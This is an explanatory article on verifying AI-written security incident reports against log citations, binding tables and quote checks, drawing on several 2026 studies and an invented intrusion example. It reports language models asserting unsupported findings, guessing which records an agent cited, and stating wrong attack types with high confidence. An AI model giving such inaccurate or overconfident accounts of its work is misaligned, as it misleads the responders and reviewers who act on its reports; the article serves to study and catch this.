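# Checking AI-generated intrusion findings against log citations and rerunnable queries

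## What an AI investigation report claims and what a reviewer must check

Organisations keep logs of activity on their computer networks, such as who signed in, which program started which, and which machine sent data where. When they suspect a break-in, someone searches those logs and writes an account of what the intruder did. Language models now do part of this work. An *investigation agent* is a language model that queries security logs in several steps and reports its conclusions. People act on these reports by resetting passwords, disconnecting machines or closing the case, so someone has to check each report first. The agent saves time only if this check is faster than a fresh investigation.

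### Alerts, log records and the searchable store

A security operations centre (SOC) usually does this work. It consists of the people, procedures and tools an organisation uses to monitor its own systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of SOC staff. Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents and decide what to escalate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

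An alert is an automatic notice that activity matches a detection rule or departs from what is normal. It may come from a network monitoring system, software on an individual computer, or a rule that combines several logs. An alert is only a suspicion, and usually a mistaken one. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operations centre (SOC) in which about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an agent that dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

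The alert is based on *log records*. A log record is a stored entry that describes one event, with a time, a source and an identifier. A record of a program starting might list the computer, the user account, the program and the other program that launched it. Each record contains only the fields that one piece of software wrote down.

Most SOCs gather these records in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. Practitioner guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. Analysts search it by writing queries, such as one for all connections to a given address between two times. Query languages differ between products, and so do the logs that go in. One source may label a field "src_ip" while another uses "sourceAddress", and logs from different time zones must be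 aligned before analysts can tell which of two events came first.

A SIEM also holds data only from the systems the organisation has connected to it. In the guidance's example, a company collects logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and sign-ins on a Windows network. The SIEM then misses everything that happens on the other two.

Neither a person nor a model can read all the logs. Ndichu and colleagues report practitioners' figures of tens to hundreds of billions of events a day for large SIEM deployments. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, a 2026 system description, notes that evidence of a single incident is scattered across intrusion detection, network and endpoint logs, and that feeding the raw logs to a language model is impractical. The agent therefore has to query the logs, and the only evidence it has about the incident is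 what those queries return.

### From alert to report

An AI investigation can start from very little information. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Legion Security, places agents in simulated companies and gives them a short alert. In one example, a mail filter has flagged a suspicious message to a named employee. The agent receives the time, the mailbox address and an instruction to establish the full scope of the activity, list the indicators of compromise (traces such as internet addresses and domains that point to an intrusion) and determine the impact. It must find everything else itself, among some 600,000 events in one of the companies, with at most 20 calls to the model.

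In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a small workflow whose steps are easy to follow. The alert reads "Suspicious behaviour", and the logs cover half an hour on a web server.

1. A fixed overview query counts the events and alerts and lists the most frequent alert types and addresses.
2. A first model call reads the alert and the overview and plans the search. It picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search of the remaining logs.
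3. Ordinary software runs the plan, inside the time window and with a limit of one to five rows per query.
4. A second model call turns the results into a summary with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. A third model call gives the verdict: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of another round. The loop runs at most twice.

The last call receives only the summary, not the log records, so a mistake in the summary carries over into the verdict.

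The queries make a large difference. When Eilertsen and colleagues gave four models only the alert and the overview, none of 400 runs on logs from a real attack window reached the verdict "malicious". With the full workflow, between 81 and 100 per cent of runs did, depending on the model. The test covers a single attack scenario with a hypothetical alert, and its designers call it a proof of concept. It also scores only the verdict, so a run that answers "malicious" counts as correct even if the rest of its summary is wrong. A response team needs the rest of the summary to decide which account to lock and which machine to examine.

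Agents with more freedom choose each query based on the results of the last. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent three unverified leads, one from the intrusion and two from ordinary activity. In one run, the model GPT-6 Astra investigated a reconstruction of a 2019 intrusion linked to the hacking group APT27. It followed a web request to a suspicious file, found the program that had created the file, traced further programs from there and ended at an outbound network connection. This took 22 operations, including 14 searches and 7 look-ups of individual records, which together returned 152 distinct record identifiers. The model's report described 17 activities, cited 39 records from the incident and left the method of exploitation as a hypothesis.

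Reports in this benchmark follow a fixed form that lists each activity with its time, the machines and programs involved, a confidence level and the identifiers of the supporting records. Guesses belong in separate fields for hypotheses and uncertainties. Many other reports are less structured, but a reviewer can break any report into claims, findings and citations. A *claim* is one statement that can be judged true or false on its own. A *finding* is a conclusion of the investigation, usually made up of several claims. A *citation* points from a claim to a log record or a query result.

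Breaking the report into parts matters because the prose can hide how they depend on one another. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes how a wrong early hypothesis leads an agent to a poor query, whose results then reinforce the hypothesis. The finished report may be consistent and still rest on a first step that nobody examined.

Designers try to prevent unsupported claims by giving the model instructions. A prompt printed in *SherAgent* (2026) tells the agent to identify the root cause and the intruder's way in, and prohibits speculative reasoning. Eilertsen and colleagues likewise tell their summarising model never to invent data. Such instructions are not evidence that a particular report complies, and an agent told to identify the intruder's way in may well give an answer even when the logs do not contain one.

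### Is it true, is it supported, is it complete?

A reviewer of such a report must separately check whether each claim is true, whether the supplied evidence supports it, and whether the report omits anything important.

A claim is true if it matches what happened on the network. The reviewer can seldom observe that directly, because the events are over and only their traces remain. A *supported claim* is one that the evidence provided with it establishes. A claim can easily be true without being supported. In an example from Eilertsen and colleagues, the output cites 286 failed sign-ins to one account, all from the address that stands for the server itself, as evidence that an attacker was guessing passwords. The dataset's labels place a password-guessing attack in the same period, so the claim is probably true. But the count alone does not establish it, because a program on the server that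 kept retrying an expired password could produce much the same count.

A claim can also match its record in every detail and still be false because the record is wrong. A clock that runs an hour fast can make two events appear in the wrong order, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that intruders modify or delete logs to hide their activity.

Wang and colleagues define exactly when a set of records supports an action in an attack. For each action, they list the combinations of records that would establish it and call each combination a *witness*. A set supports the action if it contains every record in at least one witness. One record is often not enough. For example, a file-creation record may identify the creator only by a process number, so a second record is needed to link that number to a program. Of the actions that the benchmark's full logs can support, 70.1 per cent need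 two or more records.

They then apply the same test to three sets of records: those available in the log store (*E*), those that the agent's queries returned (*D*) and those that the report cites for its activities (*C*). In a valid report each set lies inside the one before it:

*C* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *E*

Comparing *E*, *D* and *C* shows where support was lost. If *E* contains no witness, the logs cannot establish the action. If *E* contains one and *D* does not, the agent failed to find it. If *D* contains one and *C* does not, the agent retrieved the evidence but did not cite all of it. This last case occurred in the APT27 run, where the agent's queries returned a witness for all thirteen attack actions but its citations supported only ten. For one of the other three, the report cited records of a program starting and loading a library but omitted the record of the program ending, which the benchmark's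 rule also required. A reviewer who looked only at the cited records could not have established that action.

A citation can also be genuine but too weak to support the sentence. Wang and colleagues discuss a Windows record of the creation of a named scheduled task, an instruction to run a program at set times. The record establishes that the task exists and how someone configured it, but a reviewer needs further evidence that the task later ran or survived a restart.

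Checking the citations for each claim cannot show that the whole report is complete. Every claim may be true and well supported while the report omits a second compromised machine. Auditors have long distinguished "occurrence", which means that recorded events happened, from "completeness", which means that every event was recorded, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao discusses claims that organisations make about their own AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to intrusion reports. In his example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A single authenticated email without the required approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the logs captured every email and must then find that each one was approved. If the auditor can neither contradict nor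 support the claim, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

The same three verdicts suit an intrusion report. The third matters most, since a reviewer under pressure will want to settle on yes or no. The asymmetry applies here too, as one record can refute a sentence containing "every", "only" or "no other", but confirming it depends on how much the logs cover. Checking the logs cannot catch some omissions because, as Zhao notes, no field in a log reveals an event that was never written.

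Amouyal and colleagues found that when an intruder spread activity over weeks, agents often detected the first suspicious event but failed to trace what followed. Their agents also listed harmless items as signs of the attack. A report that lists everything suspicious will omit little, but it will wrongly flag many machines that were not compromised. A reviewer who is inclined to trust the agent can miss both omissions and false positives, since reports with either fault read smoothly.

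### An invented incident

The company, the intrusion and the agent's report in this example are invented. FIN-07 is a computer in the finance department, HR-03 is one in human resources, and FILE-02 is a file server. The user j.ortega works in finance, and 198.51.100.23 is an internet address outside the company. PowerShell is a tool built into Windows for running commands and scripts, and both administrators and intruders use it daily. The company's SIEM holds many records from one morning, including these seven.

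| Record | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 08:57:10 | j.ortega signs in from an address new to that account |
| P1 | 09:14:33 | Word starts PowerShell on FIN-07 |
| P2 | 09:15:02 | PowerShell writes the file upd.exe |
| T1 | 09:18:47 | Scheduled task created to run upd.exe |
| A2 | 09:31:05 | j.ortega logs on from FIN-07 to FILE-02 |
| N1 | 09:44:10 | FILE-02 sends 212 MB to 198.51.100.23 |
| N2 | 10:12:40 | HR-03 connects to 198.51.100.23 |

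Each letter stands for a type of log: A for account sign-ins, P for programs and the files they write, T for scheduled tasks, and N for network connections.

The agent's report makes six claims. Square brackets hold its citations, and Q1 is a query that returned zero rows, meaning no records.

| Claim | Text | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Word started PowerShell at 09:14:33 | [P1] |
| C2 | A scheduled task was created to run upd.exe | [T1] |
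| C3 | upd.exe stole passwords from memory | [P2] |
| C4 | 212 MB of payroll files were stolen | [N1] |
| C5 | No host except FILE-02 contacted 198.51.100.23 | [query Q1, zero rows] |
| C6 | The intruder entered through a phishing email | none |

Some of the claims fail when checked, although in order they form a plausible story: a deceptive email, a malicious document, stolen passwords, stolen files, and an intrusion confined to one route out of the network. A1 does not appear in the report.

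## Tying each claim to a log record

C1, C3 and C4 each cite a single log record, so a reviewer can open that record and compare it with the sentence. The comparison has four steps:

1. Check that the cited record exists in the log store.
2. Check that a saved link, the *binding*, connects the citation label to that record.
3. Check that the values in the claim match the values in the record.
4. Check that the record establishes the claim.

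C1 passes every step. It states that Word started PowerShell at 09:14:33, and it cites P1. Suppose the SIEM holds this event as entry 48213 in FIN-07's program log, and a table saved with the report links the label "P1" to that entry. The reviewer looks up the number and finds the entry, which lists the time as 09:14:33, Word as the launching program and PowerShell as the program launched. The claim contains nothing beyond those fields, so the record establishes it, provided the log is accurate.

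Claim C3 is that upd.exe stole passwords from memory, and it cites P2. That record exists, the label is bound to it, and the only value in the claim, the file name, matches. But P2 shows PowerShell writing upd.exe to disk, and none of the seven records shows that upd.exe ran. C3 may still be true, but to support it the agent would need at least a record of upd.exe starting and another of it reading the memory of the Windows process that holds sign-in secrets.

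C4 is the claim that 212 MB of payroll files were stolen. The amount matches N1, which shows FILE-02 sending 212 MB to an outside address. N1 contains no file names, so it doesn't support the word "payroll". Whether the files were "stolen" depends on who started the transfer and whether the company had allowed it, since a backup to a rented server could leave the same record.

A program can look up a record, find a label in a table and compare values, and all three claims would pass those steps. The last step usually needs judgement, because someone has to decide which events would make the sentence true. People can sometimes decide this in advance by listing the witnesses for each action, as APTInvestBench does, and a program can then apply the list.

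### Building an identifier for each record

A reviewer can look up a record only if it has an identifier that leads to it alone. Many log products assign one. Where they do not, software can compute one from the record's location, as Khatiwala, Addai and Xu did in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026). They worked on a copy of a Samsung phone from a forensics competition, which contained 2,864 databases. Software exported the databases row by row, and the model GPT-4 picked out items such as names, email addresses and search terms. Each row had an identifier with three parts, joined by underscores:

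first 8 characters of SHA-256(device + file path + database name) _ table name _ row number

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length and always gives the same string for the same text. In the paper's example, row 42 of the "messages" table in a WhatsApp database gets the identifier 788492af_messages_42. The identifier is *deterministic*, meaning anyone who starts from the same copy of the phone will compute the same one.

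The identifier depends on where the row is stored, not on what it contains, so someone could rewrite the message in row 42 without changing its identifier. To detect edits, an investigator needs a second hash, computed over the contents at the time of collection. The shortened hash allows only about 4.3 billion values. For the databases on this phone, the chance that at least two rows share an identifier is roughly one in a thousand, but a large log store would need a longer hash.

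Khatiwala and colleagues report 100 per cent "chain-of-custody adherence", meaning that every extracted item kept its identifier and other source details. They treat this as proof of full traceability. The score is narrower than chain of custody in forensics, which is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. In the same test, GPT-4 extracted 42 items from 2,000 rows, and two of the items were false. Four of the 72 links between items were invalid, including one between an email address and Twitter that no log supported. The false items also had identifiers, so they did not lower the score. A reviewer can therefore find the row behind every item, but the item may still misstate that row.

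One of the paper's examples shows this. The stored text contains an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro", but the model's cleaned-up version begins "heisenbergcarro", with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The difference may be a typo in the paper, since a table elsewhere keeps the longer spelling. Either way, both spellings have the same identifier, so a reviewer would notice the difference only by comparing the values.

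### Binding a citation label to its record

Full identifiers are long, so agents often cite short labels such as P1 that have meaning only within one run. If an agent numbers the results of every query from 1, the same label may refer to several records. The reviewer then needs a mapping from labels to records that was saved during the run. Without one, the correct verdict is that the evidence does not show which record the agent meant. Similarly, in his worked audit, Zhao marks the approval of one email "undecidable" because the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link the email to a user's approval, and the mail server's log for that hour is lost.

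In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also stop at that verdict. They used saved runs of AI agents doing tasks at a simulated bank, such as paying a bill. Before each action, the agent was supposed to write a short account of it, with a "Basis" list naming the inputs it relied on by labels such as in-3. A fixed rule selected 64 usable cases from 96 candidate runs. Each case concerns one action and one value the agent used in it, such as a payee's account number.

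Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answered three questions: whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The researchers either supplied or withheld the table of bindings and kept the rest of the evidence the same.

Two sets define the correct answers to the second and third questions. For a value *s* and an action *a*:

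*H*(*s*, *a*) = {locations of the external records from before *a* that contain *s*}

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* is a label in the agent's Basis for *a*}

The function *m* is the binding table, so *m*(in-3) is the location of the record that in-3 refers to. The symbol ∩ means the members that both sets share. *H* contains every earlier record in which the value occurs, and *J* contains those that the agent also cited. A text search is enough to find *H*, but finding *J* usually requires the table.

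Yun and colleagues scored each answer against the full saved record, which the models did not see, and against the packet of evidence that the models did see. They used four scores, each 1 or 0 (*D* here is a score and has nothing to do with the set *D* of retrieved records in APTInvestBench):

- *W* is 1 if the answer matches the full record.
- *G* is 1 if the answer is *grounded*, meaning that it is exactly the answer the packet justifies. Sometimes that answer is an *abstention*, an explicit statement that the evidence does not settle the question.
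- *D* is 1 if the answer is grounded and *definite*, so that it is not an abstention.
- *U* is 1 if the answer is *unsupported*, meaning that it asserts something the packet cannot establish.

Let *y* be the model's answer, *v* the answer that the packet justifies, and ⊥ an abstention. Then *G* = 1 when *y* = *v*, and *D* = 1 when *y* = *v* and *y* ≠ ⊥. The total for *G* minus the total for *D* is the number of justified abstentions. *U* is not the opposite of *G*, because an answer that omits one of two correct records is wrong but asserts nothing unsupported.

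The case rcase-001 shows how the scores work. The agent read a file containing a bill, and the result, stored at act-01.result, included the payee's account number. Its next action sent money to that account and gave in-3 as its Basis. A text search finds the number in one earlier record, so *H* = {act-01.result}. The result of the transfer repeats the number but comes too late to count. The binding table links in-3 to act-01.result, so *J* = {act-01.result} as well. Without the table, in-3 could refer to the bill or to some other input, and the justified answer is an abstention. Sonnet gave the same answer both times:

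| Binding table | Justified answer | Sonnet's answer | *W* | *G* | *D* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | abstention | act-01.result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Supplied | act-01.result | act-01.result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sonnet's first answer was a correct guess, and a reasonable one, since only one earlier record contained the number. But a reviewer with the same packet could not have told it from a wrong guess. Sonnet's second answer was a finding that someone else could check.

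The binding table affected the justified answer in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, either the agent had recorded no Basis or the answer was an empty set whatever the labels meant. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Model | Binding table | Justified abstentions | Supported definite answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
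| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

A test that scored only correctness would have marked 22 of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers as correct. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number of grounded answers from 26 to 49. Most of the benefit came from adding evidence to answers that had been right by luck. In four of the 28 cases, a reader who guessed by picking the most plausible record would have been wrong, because the agent had cited none of the records that contained the value.

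Two other results bear on how to write citations. In an earlier comparison on the same cases, both models always abstained on the citation question when they saw only the log of actions and results. When they also saw the agent's account, with its labels but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The models apparently guess once they have a label to explain. Replacing labels such as in-3 with random strings did not reliably prevent this. In the 28 cases, Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

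A simple matching program outperformed both models, answering all 64 cases correctly with or without the table. It searched for the value, looked up the labels if it had a table, and abstained if it lacked a binding it needed. Its perfect score is expected, since the same operations define the correct answer, but it is a good reason not to give these steps to a language model. Even with the table, each model gave 15 answers out of 64 that the packet did not justify. The common errors were adding a record that did not belong and abstaining when the evidence was sufficient.

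The study used logs of AI agents at work, not of an intrusion, and its cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the bindings themselves, so the results do not show how often real systems lose them. No human investigators took part, and a binding table may help them more or less than it helped the models. Bindings are needed whatever these rates are, because if a label could refer to several records and nobody saved the link, even an expert can only guess.

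### Comparing the values

The values in a claim have to match the cited record, not just any record in the logs. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that accepted any number found in the files passed 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers. In the invented incident, such a check would accept "HR-03 sent 212 MB", cited to N2, because N1 contains that amount.

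A failed match does not prove that the agent invented the value. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, a 2026 paper on a database of plants and animals, describes a program that searched the source text for 5.4 million quotations a language model had supplied as evidence. The program found 90.12 per cent of them word for word. Some of the others failed because the search text had an extra backslash before each quotation mark, or because the model had quoted from a field that the program did not search. Windows file paths can cause the same trouble in security logs because JSON, a common storage format, doubles every backslash. A program checking logs also needs to convert times to one time zone before comparing them.

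The program should standardise the quotation and the cited record before comparing them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a 2026 study, the software converts quotation marks and dashes to their plain forms and collapses extra spaces. It then accepts a quotation only if it appears unbroken in the cited passage and has at least two words and eight characters. The minimum length prevents a match on a stray word. A log checker would need a different minimum, because the two-word rule would reject an internet address quoted on its own.

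When a value still does not match, a person should check it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict checker and found that most of the claims it could not verify were traceable, 57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another.

### Holmes and the verbatim-quote rule

Some designers require the agent to copy its evidence word for word. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Ordinary software monitors the traffic and, when the volume becomes abnormal, extracts details from captured packets into a text called the Evidence Pack. A language model reads this text and reports the type of attack, a list of key evidence and a confidence score. Under the system's Quote Rule, each item of key evidence must contain at least one string of characters copied exactly from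 the Evidence Pack.

This makes part of the review quick, because the reviewer can search the Evidence Pack for the quoted string and fail the item if it is absent. But the rule is only an instruction in the model's prompt. The automatic validation that Chen and colleagues describe checks the report's format, such as whether fields are missing, so an operator who wants to enforce the rule should add a program that searches the pack for every quotation.

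A finding can also quote the log exactly and still be wrong. The paper lists ten incidents from a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks, and the model identified the attack type correctly in six. In one of the others, about 97.7 per cent of the relevant packets carried only an acknowledgement flag (ACK), which is typical of an ACK flood. With a confidence of 0.95, the model reported a SYN flood, which consists of requests to open connections. A report with this error could still satisfy the Quote Rule by quoting the 97.7 per cent figure exactly. Two of the four errors were milder, because the model gave the general class of attack but not the specific type. Ten incidents analysed by one small model are too few to estimate an error rate.

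The rule also allows a model to quote the one line that fits its conclusion and omit the lines that contradict it. The Evidence Pack is itself a summary, containing calculated ratios and samples from a limited number of packets, so a reviewer who finds the quotation there must still open the original packet capture to confirm what happened on the network.

### Judging whether the record establishes the claim

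In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) used a program to enforce a quotation rule and counted the errors that remained. Their agent read security advisories and clinical-trial registrations and judged short yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an advisory lists the version that fixes a flaw. The program accepted a judgement only if the agent had opened the text and quoted at least eight consecutive characters from it. It rejected 72 of 370 judgements, all because the quotation was not exact. Of the 298 it accepted, 30 were wrong according to the reference answers, which came from database fields. In 11 of those, the agent had judged that an advisory named a package or version that was not in its text, although the quotation was real. Some of the 30 errors are debatable because the advisory and the database use different names for a product.

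The gap can be much wider when the claims are full sentences. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline for every claim. A program checked that each quotation was exact, and another language model judged whether it supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. Nearly all the rest were partly supported, because the quotation lacked some detail in the claim. The best model had full support for 78.3 per cent of its claims.

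Zhang and colleagues found much of the missing support by searching the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. The additional quotations raised its fully supported share to 85.1 per cent. The APT27 report also left retrieved evidence uncited. A reviewer who finds a claim only partly supported should therefore ask for the missing record before rejecting it.

The report should present C3 as a hypothesis unless a search finds records of upd.exe running and reading the protected memory. P2 may well have led the agent to write C3, since intruders often save a password-stealing tool to disk before running it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that merely influenced it. P2 can explain how the agent came to suspect password theft without being evidence that the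 theft took place.

C4 is only partly supported, so the reviewer can split it into three statements. The first is that FILE-02 sent 212 MB to 198.51.100.23, which N1 establishes. The second is that the data consisted of payroll files. To support this, the agent would have to find records of a program on FILE-02 reading those files and another record linking that program to the outgoing connection. The third is that the transfer was unauthorised, which depends on who started it and what the company permits. The reviewer can accept the first statement and send the other two back with a list of the records they need.

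## How often AI-written reports contain unsupported claims

A reviewer can count C4 as one partly supported claim, or split it into one supported claim and two unsupported ones. Any published rate of unsupported claims depends on how finely the reviewers split them.

### Splitting a report and labelling its claims

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had three language models write reports on the contents of two Android phones. They then divided the reports into single claims, which they call *atomic claims*, splitting a compound sentence only when the parts kept its meaning and context. For example, "PowerShell started on FIN-07 at 09:14:33 and wrote a file 29 seconds later" contains two claims, and the second must name the program and the computer so that a reader can check it.

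Each claim received one of five labels, shown here with examples from the invented incident.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence establishes the factual content | C1, C2 |
| Unsupported | The evidence neither establishes nor contradicts the claim | C3, C6 |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with the claim | C5 (N2 shows HR-03 contacting the address) |
| Overstated or incomplete | The claim goes beyond the evidence or omits a necessary qualification | C4 |
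| Excluded | The text has no factual content to judge | "Further review is recommended" |

When several labels fit a sentence, the first one in this order applies: excluded, contradicted, overstated, supported, unsupported. A sentence with four correct details and one that conflicts with the log therefore counts as contradicted. "Unsupported" applies only when no other label fits, so it covers both invented claims and true statements that nobody has proved.

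Two of the six claims in the invented report (33 per cent) are supported under these rules. If the reviewer splits C4 into its three statements, three of eight claims (38 per cent) are supported and none is overstated. A low count of overstated claims may therefore result more from how finely the reviewer split the claims than from careful writing.

People could also disagree about the labels. "Unsupported" fits C3 better than "overstated" because P2 establishes no part of the alleged password theft, whereas N1 does establish that 212 MB left FILE-02. Someone could still call C3 overstated, because it starts from a real record and claims more than the record shows.

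Poor splitting can also distort automatic scoring. *LODESTONE* (2026), a system that reconstructs attacks from system events, instructs its report generator to state one fact per step. The generator sometimes put several facts in a step, but the judge model could match only one fact to each step and counted the others as missing. When the researchers let a step match several facts, measured recall for the same reports rose from 70 to 74 per cent.

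An agent can save the reviewer some of this work by submitting its claims separately. *GSAR* (2026) defines an investigation report as a set of atomic claims, each with its own evidence references, plus a prose summary. The reviewer still has to read the summary, because joining two supported claims with "therefore" adds the claim that the second follows from the first.

### Why one score is not enough

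Das and colleagues scored three properties of a report separately:

- *Support rate* = supported claims ÷ all claims except excluded ones
- *Citation validity* = valid citations ÷ citations required
- *Fact recall* = reference facts that appear in the report ÷ all facts on the reference list

A report can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. A report containing only C1 would have a perfect support rate but very low recall. A report in which every sentence is correct can still fail on citation validity if its labels don't refer to anything.

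Researchers can calculate recall because they prepare the list of facts beforehand. No such list exists in a real incident, so a reviewer has to look for omissions in other ways, though they can still measure support and citation validity from the report and the logs.

### Six reports on two Android phones

The first phone image was a public Android 13 dataset. Forensic software extracted its contents, and people reviewed the extracted fields and timestamps. Each model received the same 2,192 records, with instructions to use only this evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state any limits. The researchers had also listed 27 facts that a report should contain, which they used only for scoring.

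The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507. They wrote the reports in July 2026 without access to tools, so the study tests how well a model reports evidence it is given, not how well it searches for evidence. All three are small or older models, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete | Valid citations | Facts recovered |
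|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 156 of 203 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 168 of 189 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen | 175 of 202 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 145 of 189 | 27 of 27 |
| Llama | 85 of 142 | 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 135 | 27 of 27 |

All three reports had perfect recall, but two in five of Llama's claims lacked full support, and none of its required citations was valid. Qwen had the highest support rate, at 87 per cent against Gemini's 77, but Gemini cited its evidence more reliably. Das and colleagues note that an invalid citation may point to a real item in the wrong format or to evidence that does not exist. A reviewer can fix a formatting error in seconds, but the published count combines the two types.

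The second phone was an LG device running Android 5.1.1 that belonged to one of the researchers. For this phone, the models received 65 evidence records and a policy under which none of the records justified a reportable fact. The phone contained genuine files, timestamps and technical details, and the researchers designed the case to test whether a model would refrain from turning them into findings.

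The three reports still made 65 claims, which matches the number of records only by coincidence. Eight were supported, 38 unsupported, one contradicted and one overstated. The other 17, all Llama's, had no factual content to judge. "Unsupported" here means that the model went beyond what the policy allowed it to report, though the claim may still be true. For example, a model might write, based on a photo's timestamp, that the phone's owner took it at that hour. The owner may well have done so, but the file doesn't show who held the phone. The rate of 38 in 48 factual claims therefore doesn't estimate how often such models write falsehoods.

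Of the 612 claims across both phones, 424 were supported, 163 were unsupported, 4 were contradicted, 4 were overstated or incomplete, and 17 were excluded. A reviewer who looked only for conflicts with the evidence would have caught 4 of the 171 faulty claims. Finding the other 167 requires checking what evidence supports each claim.

The labels are less certain than the exact totals make them appear. The labellers were all doctoral researchers who also wrote the study. The first and second assessments disagreed on 118 of the 612 claims, almost a fifth, so the split between "unsupported" and "overstated" could easily shift. The researchers settled these disagreements without seeing the competing labels. Each model also wrote only one report per phone, so the study did not measure how much a second attempt would have differed.

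### False alarms in AuditBench

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents *AuditBench*, a set of 51 scenarios that test whether a model can recognise an attack in system logs. In one of its four tasks, the model decides whether an alert reflects a real attack. In the other three, it looks for persistence (ways for an intruder to keep access), lateral movement (connections that allow control of another machine) or exfiltration (data leaving the system). About half the scenarios come from the researchers' own virtual machines and the rest from OpTC, a public log collection from DARPA, the American defence research agency.

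The five models date from 2025. Each read the logs in portions of about 400 lines, and the scoring counted only activity that the model rated "high" suspicion. These are the pooled results for deciding whether an alert was real, with the logs in a condensed format:

| Model | Attacks flagged | Harmless log portions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 |
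| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 |

The Gemini models' perfect detection is weak evidence that they can recognize attacks, because an attack counted as found if the model flagged any portion of its log. A model that flags four in five portions will usually meet that standard by chance.

For the other tasks, the benchmark divides false alarms by the number of log lines, so the rates are tiny. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent on the OpTC lateral movement scenarios, but it flagged 30 harmless events and found 7 of the 19 real ones, so about four in five of its reports were wrong. Exfiltration was easier, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both OpTC cases without a false alarm.

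The researchers often got better results when they rewrote the prompts to describe what attackers typically do and to rule out common harmless causes, such as temporary files. For exfiltration, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. But the new prompt made the Gemini models slightly worse at judging alerts.

### Accurate explanations and mistaken ones

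Anand and colleagues also had another model assess the explanations for attacks that a model had correctly found. It compared each explanation with a description of what the attackers had done and rated it from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.79 for judging alerts, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement. Two researchers rated 30 of the explanations. The scoring model came within one point of their consensus in 93 per cent of cases and tended to score slightly lower.

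These averages leave out everything the models missed. GPT-5's explanations of lateral movement scored a perfect 5.00, but on the condensed logs it found only two of the 24 instances.

The researchers studied why models raised false alarms by reading the explanations for 19 errors that at least four models shared. The models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks in 18 of the 19. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as evidence of an attacker covering tracks. The task existed and had that name, so checking the values in its record would not reveal the error. The explanations also relied on the order of events, such as which program had started which, in 17 of the 19.

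Four of the 19 are debatable even though the dataset labels them harmless. They include changes to a spam filter and disabled integrity checks, which another security team might well want to investigate. Another 350 false alarms came from only one or two models and may have different causes.

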